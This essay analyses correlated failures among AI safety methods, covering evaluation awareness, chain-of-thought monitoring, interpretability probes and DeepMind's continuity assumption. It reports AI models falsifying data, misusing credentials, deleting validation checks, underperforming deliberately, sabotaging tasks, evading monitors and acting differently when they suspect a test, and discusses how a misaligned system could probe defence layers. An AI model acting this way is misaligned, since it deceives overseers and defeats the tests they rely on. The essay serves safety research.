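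Debate has a clear "no" only for deception, so the case for pairing it with representation engineering depends on that one entry. If Dung and Mai had judged debate by the standard they applied to weak-to-strong generalisation, the entry would arguably be "unclear" or "yes", and adding debate would not clearly cover anything that representation engineering leaves open.

Checking the table one column at a time also misses failures that need two conditions at once. If a model is both extremely capable and deceptive from early on, debate may fail because the judge cannot follow it, and representation engineering may fail because the model has learned to mislead it. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 20% chance of occurring and always defeats the technique vulnerable to it. Both techniques then fail 4% of the time if the conditions are independent, but 20% of the time if they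 always occur together, even though the techniques still have different failure modes. The conditions are probably connected, because Dung and Mai describe deceptive alignment as something that sufficiently capable systems may do.

A strength in one technique can normally make up for a weakness in another, but this does not apply to the safety tax, because a low tax on one technique does not reduce the tax on another. If developers decided that debate's tax was too high, they would be left with representation engineering alone and no protection against early deception. It is also unclear whether the two techniques can work together, because representation engineering fits the standard training process, whereas debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Dung and Mai call for research on how to add debate to standard training, and whether a small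 amount of debate would be enough to stop deception from emerging early.

Some experimental evidence supports combining safeguards that act in different ways. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering selected dangerous material out of a model's training data together with circuit-breaking, a kind of representation engineering that disrupts internal patterns associated with harmful behaviour. Adding circuit-breaking to filtering made models more resistant to attacks that put examples in the prompt and to attacks that manipulate a model's internal activity, but it improved resistance to tampering only slightly, if at all. The experiment didn't involve debate or a model that was trying to deceive its developers.

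By the table alone, Scientist AI and representation engineering are a better pair. In every column, at least one of the two has a clear "no", which is true of no other pair. Dung and Mai do not single out this combination, but they mention that a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent, and engineers could apply representation engineering to that agent. The high safety tax would remain, and nobody knows whether a sufficiently capable Scientist AI is possible.

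### How far to trust the scores

The scores are the judgements of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. In several places their text contradicts their table. For iterated amplification, they write that systems working on different parts of a task may deceive people or collude, but the table has "no" for both. For Scientist AI, they conclude that capability is a failure mode, but the table has "unclear". They first call bad generalisation a key failure mode of representation engineering, then write in their discussion of results that the technique is not prone to it. In that discussion they also give the technique a moderate safety tax, but the table has a low one. The version they published in July 2026 repeats all these discrepancies.

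Some of the discrepancies between the text and the table affect the recommendations. Dung and Mai favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification because these have the fewest failure modes, but in the table representation engineering has two, the same as iterated amplification. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four and looks like a much weaker hedge against deception. The table is probably right about representation engineering and generalisation, since otherwise pairing representation engineering with debate would cover every condition instead of almost every one. None of the discrepancies affects the rows for RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong generalisation, so the finding that these cheap techniques share most of their weaknesses still holds.

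Counting failure modes cannot show how likely the techniques are to fail together. A "yes" can mean anything from a small chance of failure to near certainty, under a condition that may be likely or remote. A technique with five improbable failure modes could be safer than a technique with one probable failure mode. The totals also depend on which conditions Dung and Mai chose to list and how finely they divided them. For example, if they had split capability into extreme levels and sudden jumps, RLHF would have looked less like RLAIF.

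The comparison also covers only part of a safety portfolio. Dung and Mai leave out evaluations, monitoring and governance, which can limit harm even if alignment is imperfect. They consider these methods promising because they work so differently from alignment techniques. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) divides safety methods into aligning a system, constraining its capabilities, and containing it if it is misaligned. Most of Dung and Mai's techniques belong in the first group. Automatic shutdowns, continual monitoring and limits on computing power would add rows with different weaknesses, although an AI monitor could still collude with the system it monitors. The new rows would also need new columns for weaknesses such as models recognizing when they are being evaluated and governments failing to regulate effectively.

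### When an adversary looks for the gaps

All of this treats failure modes as conditions that may or may not occur, but a misaligned AI system could look for ways to bring them about. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post from October 2025, argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and attack each at its weakest point. If no layer is robust enough to stop it, it may get through them all, and developers would have done better to build a single very secure layer. *The solution to alignment is many not one* also acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break every protection at once, which would make their failures perfectly correlated. On this view, Dung and Mai's comparison reveals little about the most important cases, because the adversary can make unrelated protections fail together.

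A uniform set of safeguards is easier to attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which inputs crafted to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. An attacker can therefore practise on one model and use the results against another.

Computer security has faced a similar objection for decades, because an attacker who can defeat one defence should have little trouble with a second copy of it. The best reply, from Littlewood and Strigini's *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), is that the value of a second defence depends on how it differs from the first. Their example is the 13 root servers that help direct traffic on the internet. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server must do about 13 times the work. If all the servers have the same back door, attacking 13 takes little more effort than attacking one.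 And if corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the whole set, each additional server gives the attacker another way in.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that probability applies to security even though attacks are deliberate, because the attacker doesn't know everything about the defences and the defender doesn't know which attack will come next. The formula for two different methods of writing software therefore applies to two layers of security, with attacks in place of inputs. Designers should choose each layer to be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

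An invented example shows how far this can help against an adversary who chooses the attack. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and each layer misses 5% of one type and 60% of the other. Suppose also that the layers' misses are independent within each type. The table shows how often an attack gets through both layers.

| Two layers (invented figures) | Random attack | Attacker picks the best type |
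|---|---|---|
| Both are weak against the same type | 18.1% | 36% |
| Each is weak against a different type | 3% | 3% |
| Each is weak against a different type, but both miss 90% of a third type that makes up 1% of attacks | 3.8% | 81% |

In the second row, the attacker gains nothing by choosing the attack type, because each layer tends to catch the types that the other tends to miss. The third row is almost as good against random attacks, but an attacker who discovers the rare third type will usually succeed. An intelligent adversary therefore makes it more important to compare failure modes, and to look for shared weaknesses that would be too rare to matter in an ordinary accident.

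Even the second row offers limited protection if the adversary can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has a 3% chance of success, the adversary has a better than even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. Failed attempts must therefore alert someone who can intervene. *The solution to alignment is many not one* relies partly on this, arguing that a misaligned system will not know exactly which protections it faces and cannot find out without triggering an alarm. This secrecy is hard to maintain when companies publish their safety methods and train models on public text. The essay also argues that some safeguards directly limit a system's capabilities, which makes it less able to defeat the others. That argument is more promising, but limiting capabilities imposes a safety tax on the developer.

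These replies work best against an adversary whose abilities are limited and at least partly known. Littlewood and Strigini admit that extrapolating from past data is nearly impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A superintelligent system would be even harder to predict. Debate and representation engineering share a weakness in generalisation, which would be a serious problem against such a system even if it seldom caused accidents, because a deceptive model could behave well throughout training and wait to misbehave until it met a situation that its training did not cover.

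## Models that recognise tests, and the methods this weakens together

A deceptive model can save its misbehaviour for real use only if it can tell real use from a test. Many papers call this ability, test recognition, "evaluation awareness". The main methods of checking whether a model is safe all rely on it behaving roughly the same whether or not it is observed, so test recognition could cause them all to fail together.

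### Three kinds of evidence that need representative behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes behavioural evaluations by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days, did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model's written reasoning so often mentioned the possibility of a test.

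An alignment audit is a broad search for failures in a model. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to run this search on its models. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. Audits can therefore expose bad behaviour even in models that often recognise tests, but an audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

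Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, usually by having a second model check it for signs of bad intent. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour and the model doesn't write differently because it expects to be monitored.

Test recognition can weaken evaluations, audits and the monitoring of written reasoning. In an evaluation, a model may respond to its guess about what the test measures. An audit adds more scenarios, but they are artificial too. According to Infobae, OpenAI's strongest models readily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. Evaluators can discount a result if the model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test, but they lose that warning if the model notices the test and doesn't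 write this down.

### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that test recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed up that work and found that reasoning about graders and oversight increased during training aimed at capability. Developers may therefore get more of this reasoning without trying to teach it.

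| What researchers measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition during the experimental training run | 2% | 20.6% |
| Recognition when evaluators asked the model afterwards | 12.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 45.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Unprompted mentions of a test by the same two models | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Written recognition in Apollo's tests, at equal reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
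| Written recognition in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic audits in which internal readings tied recognition to a choice | 32% (Claude Opus 5) | 43% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The measures differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The second and third rows come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses them to show how misleading a model's written remarks can be. Opus 4.6 identified tests more than three times as often as Opus 4.5 when asked, but mentioned them unprompted about a fifth as often. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that recognition was declining. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not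 always say so.

Using models from several developers offers little protection. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research, the group behind the finding, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

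Developers can make tests more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers simulated how a new model would behave in use and found rates of test recognition close to those in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. For Astra, OpenAI replayed coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models and had Astra write the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed test recognition in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on another comparison, in which a judge model saw both versions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would score 50%. However, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and later models may recognise tests that look realistic to earlier ones.

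### The decline of written reasoning as evidence

Astra's written reasoning is also less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested this by having a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. Nobody had asked Astra to conceal anything. The monitor generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often omitted the relevant evidence. Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning.

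The more alarming findings come from adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting internal monitors. The overview emphasises that these findings mainly show what Astra can do when told to, and that overall it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one sabotage evaluation, a specialised monitor that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught almost every attempt.

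OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be confined to tasks that need little written reasoning, but that category is growing. AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models instructions such as to reason only in lower-case letters. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, whereas Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%.

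In some cases GPT-6 Astra tried to avoid monitoring simply because it knew it was being monitored, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do. Awareness of oversight can therefore directly make a model's written reasoning less reliable, as well as the test results that this reasoning is supposed to check. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. In a later system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better able to evade monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

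Written reasoning would be hard to replace. An expert quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said it was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

### How the damage reaches safety cases and rules

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors examine evidence that complements its own safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

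A model that recognised tests without writing this down could weaken three of these four supports at once. It could pass the strong tests and make its reasoning appear detectable. The record of internal use would then be weaker evidence too, because it shows only that monitors caught no attempt. The claim about training depends less on the model's behaviour under observation, because Apollo can partly check it against training data and records of interventions.

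An invented example shows why adding tests may not help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model passes each test 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 95% of the time if it does. The table gives the chance that a model that has passed is misaligned.

| Invented figures | After one pass | After two passes | After very many passes |
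|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model never recognises tests | 2.3% | 0.5% | close to 0% |
| Even chance that it recognises every test or none | 6.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

In the second row, the first test removes most of the doubt that testing can remove. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce the remaining 5.3%, which is the chance that the model is misaligned and recognises every test.

The error can also carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. If test recognition had made Fable 5 look safer than it was, comparing Opus 5 with it would carry the error into the assessment of Opus 5. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, also describes a risk rating that stayed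 at "very low" while written statements recognising a test became more common.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities may also stay below the threshold at which safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI observed undetected underperformance only when it instructed Astra to underperform, which shows that Astra can do this but not that it is inclined to. Vague thresholds make it hard to tell how much underperformance would matter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have triggered its next threshold for biological risk.

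### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as writing that reasoning about graders and oversight "does not in itself cause harm", although it is a prerequisite for getting around some safeguards. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written recognition of a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

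The most informative evidence for this view comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. If recognising a test made models behave better, they should have done better in the test than in real use. All six did worse, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

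Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved results substantially in opposite directions. Without such hints, models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials succeeded 22.8% of the time. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and the sample was small, with six models from one company. Still, the study is good evidence that merely recognising a test does not necessarily improve a model's behaviour. It also means that a safety score can partly measure how well a model guesses the purpose of the test.

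Other experiments found that recognition alone does affect behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note telling them that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described experiments that suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting that a scenario is fake. The model then wrote less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a similar intervention on that model modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour and had limited effects elsewhere.

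The effect of recognising a test can change between versions of one model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, covered a single task and is explicitly tentative. If the result holds up, finding that recognition made no difference to one model would be weak evidence that it makes no difference to the next version.

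These results suggest that the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use varies in size and direction with the model and the test, so models don't always behave better in tests. Suspecting a test may also make a model behave worse. In some simulated cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets, and its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was a simulation. AISI could not tell how far this explained the attacks. It warned against dismissing them, because models from other companies had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before taking harmful actions.

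The best outcome would be a model that recognises tests and behaves the same anyway. Anthropic encourages this in the written principles it gives Claude. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often recognition shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. To show that behaviour is the same, researchers would have to compare runs in which a model believes it is being tested with runs in which it doesn't. They would need a way to read or control that belief, which interpretability could provide.

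### Interpretability as a hedge

Interpretability could reveal test recognition that a model does not write down. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts, one beginning "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and record the activations, the numbers that make up the model's internal state at a given layer. They average the differences to obtain a direction v, then score any new prompt x by how far its activations a(x) point along it:

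v = average of [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

score(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

A low score means the model's internal state resembles its state when told that it faces an evaluator. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 similar probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets, and compared them with cruder signals such as prompt length. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to compare models of different sizes and found that the signal grew with scale.

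In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that a probe of model activations could partly distinguish real users' prompts from test prompts in all six open-weight models they examined. At the best layer, the probe gave a real user's prompt a higher score than a test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no written sign that the model recognised a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which outputs did. The probe may therefore detect recognition that text monitors miss, or it may detect differences in topic and format between real conversations and benchmark questions. Pushing some models' activations in the direction the probe associates with tests made them write more about tests, so that direction has at least some connection with the idea of being tested.

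Donnelly and colleagues designed a harder check by training a model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol showed when the model had recognised a test. They then examined whether three families of interpretability methods could predict the symbol from the model's activations, without any information about what it meant. They scored each method by how often it ranked a case with the symbol above one without it.

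The best of ten probes had a median score of 66% across four sets of prompts. A method that translates internal states into words reached 72%, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations reached 63%. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best of many variants. On one of the four sets, all three methods did about as well as guessing. The kind of probe that Heidari and colleagues used had a median of 49%.

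The symbol was an imperfect guide. It appeared on nearly all general-knowledge questions but on only 5% of the prompts in one set of harmful requests, and it was rare in tasks that required tools, even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated. Some apparent errors may therefore have been correct detections. The study also covers only one model, and its cues were conspicuous. A capable model trying to conceal that it recognised a test would presumably be harder to assess.

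Interpretability has revealed things that would have been hard to establish with other methods. For example, Anthropic's analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware, while carrying out some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. Reading models' internals will probably matter more as models do more without writing it down. In *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, specially trained models by default nearly always wrote it down when they recognised a test, but not when they were told to answer immediately.

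However, interpretability also relies on assumptions. A probe works only if the model represents tests in a stable form and a direction learned from obvious examples also works on subtle ones. Researchers who suppress a model's recognition of tests must also show that they have not simply made it less capable. Participants in the discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* expect that better controls can separate the two effects, but note that Anthropic did not rerun all its alignment evaluations with recognition suppressed.

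Reading a model's internals shares weaknesses with the methods it is meant to check. Anthropic took its readings of Mythos 5.2's internals from audit transcripts, so they show what happened inside the model during tests. An AI judge then scored them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, a familiar problem when language models check one another.

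Interpretability is a partial hedge. Unlike additional test scenarios, it can still work when a model behaves unrepresentatively in tests and its written reasoning does not reveal this. But researchers have so far validated it on obvious cues and artificially trained models, and it has not been reliable even there. Until it is, a developer who adds internal readings to an audit should not count them as an independent safeguard. OpenAI is investigating whether developers could monitor activations instead of written reasoning. During real use, the model would have no test to recognise, so the monitor would have to detect harmful intent before the model acted on it.

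## Google DeepMind's plan and its assumption of gradual progress

Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2025, relies on large jumps in capability from one model to the next being rare. If the next model is far more capable than the one tested, even a test that no model can recognise is of limited use. Shah and colleagues set out five assumptions about how AGI will develop, give their evidence for each, and explain how each one shaped their choice of safeguards. Readers can therefore trace which safeguards would fail together if an assumption were false.

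### The five assumptions

| Assumption | What it claims | How it shapes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation | Developers will keep building leading AI systems from large amounts of computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Safeguards suit systems built this way |
| No human ceiling | AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people | People will need AI's help to supervise AI |
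| Uncertain timelines | AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks could arrive by 2030, or much later | Safeguards must be ready for use at short notice |
| Potential for accelerating improvement | AI that automates research could speed up its own development | Safety research must speed up too |
| Approximate continuity | General capability will not jump while computing power, research effort and data grow gradually | Developers can test the plan and correct it as capability grows |

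Three of these assumptions are precautions. If advanced AI stopped improving at human level, took decades to arrive or never sped up its own development, DeepMind would have prepared for dangers that never arose. The plan is at risk only if the current paradigm ends or capabilities jump suddenly.

The argument for the current paradigm is mostly about momentum. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They also cite a study that found no technical barrier to a training run in 2030 about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. They know of no mature rival approach, and any rival would start without comparable investment or trained staff.

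Google DeepMind considers two ways it could be wrong. If progress stalled before AI became dangerous, much of the company's research would lose its relevance, but the danger would not arise either. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of its plans would no longer be appropriate and it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. The company acknowledges that a new paradigm could also bring a very different rate of progress. The two assumptions the plan most depends on could therefore fail at the same time.

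### What continuity means and what relies on it

Approximate continuity doesn't require progress to be perfectly predictable. Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements that meet three conditions:

- Not too large: no model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
- Not too frequent: surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with at reasonable expense.
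- Not too general: the improvement affects a narrow ability, so the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can accomplish.

The plan attaches no numbers to these conditions, so people could disagree about whether a given event breaks them. Its reason for the first is that severe harm usually requires a complex plan, which in turn requires reliable performance. That is less reassuring where an attacker can keep trying. The third condition is also not very reassuring if the narrow ability is itself dangerous, as hacking skill may be.

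Much of the plan depends on continuity. DeepMind decides when to prepare safeguards by forecasting when models will reach its danger thresholds. For example, it can improve misuse detection as models get better at cyberattacks, and strengthen sandboxes before any model could copy itself out of one. Shah and colleagues also give continuity as their reason for not designing safeguards against arbitrarily capable systems. They prepare for what could plausibly emerge over the next several increases in scale, and defer problems such as superintelligence, or models whose goals drift as they reason, until there is more evidence.

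A large enough jump would therefore make several bets fail at once. The forecasts would be wrong, the safeguards would be late, and the deferred problems would arrive before anyone had worked on them. Shah and colleagues concede that a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that made all human economic activity obsolete. They also reject emergency programmes as a general answer to surprises, because these are expensive and developers could not sustain them.

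### The evidence that large jumps are rare

Shah and colleagues support continuity with four claims, starting with the history of technology. When thousands of people try to improve something, they divide the work into many smaller problems. If all of these problems must be solved, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, and luck tends to average out. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first. Grace and colleagues searched for exceptions and found several events that equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Grace still concluded that such a discontinuity in AI was fairly unlikely.

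The second claim is that general capability has so far grown without sudden jumps. A cited study by Owen predicted average scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points, a wide margin for a developer trying to tell whether the next model will cross a danger threshold. Gadre and colleagues were much more accurate, predicting average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models that used a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues found a common factor in benchmark scores, something like general competence, that rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

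Individual tasks are less predictable, so the third claim is weaker. Performance on a task sometimes jumps, but rarely from guessing to more than 90% correct. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in the literature. Two of them, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen to be hard for language models, each came with roughly a tenfold increase in training compute.

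Some apparent jumps in capability come from the scoring. Suppose an answer counts only if ten words in a row are right, and a model's chance of getting each word right rises steadily from 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many reported jumps became smooth when they gave partial credit. But users and attackers usually need the whole answer. Shah and colleagues also admit that researchers may think of the smoother measure only after the jump surprises them.

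The fourth claim is that nobody has described a convincing way for a jump to occur in the future. They take threshold effects most seriously. For instance, a model might need a certain level of coherent reasoning before a whole range of abilities became available at once. They reply that other technologies also have thresholds but seldom progress in jumps.

### Inputs and calendar time

None of these claims limits how much AI can improve in a year, because Shah and colleagues measure continuity against inputs, which include research done by AI. They see a significant chance that automating AI research would produce a large jump in capability relative to calendar time, which would still be consistent with the assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that feedback loops in AI design could lead to something like a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues accept that such loops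 could speed up progress enormously, but not that they would make capability jump ahead of the inputs.

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The plan uses a standard model of research, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the amount of research effort:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, β how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and θ is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. Effort then grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, so I = cA and

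dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β + 1)

If the ratio λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Erdil and colleagues estimated this ratio from the history of several kinds of software. For computer chess, which has the best data, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For the other kinds, including computer vision, their median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway acceleration is plausible but unproven.

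The model leaves out experiments, which also use computing power and could hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges the same possible bottleneck, and in its model AI never takes over every research task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but the condition depends on how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, which nobody has measured well. Gains on researchers' individual tasks tend to produce smaller gains in total research output, because researchers' labour is only one input.

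Progress can look sudden on a calendar even without a runaway loop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how growth in computing power affects agreements to restrain AI. In its model, capability F runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (computing power used for research)^½

Total computing power doubles every six months. Because of the square root, this doubles research capacity every year if developers devote a constant share to research. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole distance would take five years at the starting pace. The formula then gives these times:

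| Part of the distance | Time taken (invented starting pace) |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 8.8 months |
| Second quarter | 3.5 months |
| Third quarter | 1.7 months |
| Last quarter | 0.9 months |

The whole progression takes about 15 months, with no sudden jumps. A laboratory that stopped to test its models at the end of each quarter would get all its results in order, but a law that took two years to pass, starting when the progression did, would take effect nine months after it ended.

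Safety research by people, like laws and treaties, depends on AI progress being gradual in calendar time, because people don't work faster when AI does. Automated research could therefore make most of the other bets in a wider portfolio fail even if DeepMind's assumption holds.

DeepMind plans to use AI to speed up safety work as well. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking. In the near term, they expect it to help safety and capability research about equally, since both involve tasks such as running experiments and preparing data. They find it hard to predict whether that balance will last.

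Relying on AI for safety research also makes the plan's two lines of defence, alignment training and containment, less able to back each other up. An AI system that is contained but not aligned may not try its best to make its successor safe, and could sabotage work that people find hard to check. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that only successful training allows each generation of AI to help align the next. If progress became too fast for human researchers, containment could still prevent some immediate harm but could not replace that training.

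### The record of 2026

The broadest evidence from 2026 supports continuity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with 161.7 for the best model in April 2026. That rise of 5.3 points is close to the 5.1 expected over that period at 14 points a year, so the index shows fast progress but no jump.

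This measures progress over time, but a rough calculation can relate it to inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that multiplying computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve at the rate in DeepMind's plan, the index should rise by about 16 points a year, close to what Epoch found. The match may be partly luck, because a comparison across models can overstate the effect of computing power when some gains came from better methods, and the growth rates are from before 2025.

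Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much less gradual. The test is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the revised paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which created it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and called it a "noticeable step-function change". The table shows these scores alongside Epoch's index.

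| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% | 167 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out 15 days apart and differ by half a point on the index, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on the games. The abrupt change was therefore in a narrow ability. Companies could also practise on the public games after March, so some of the rise may come from that practice.

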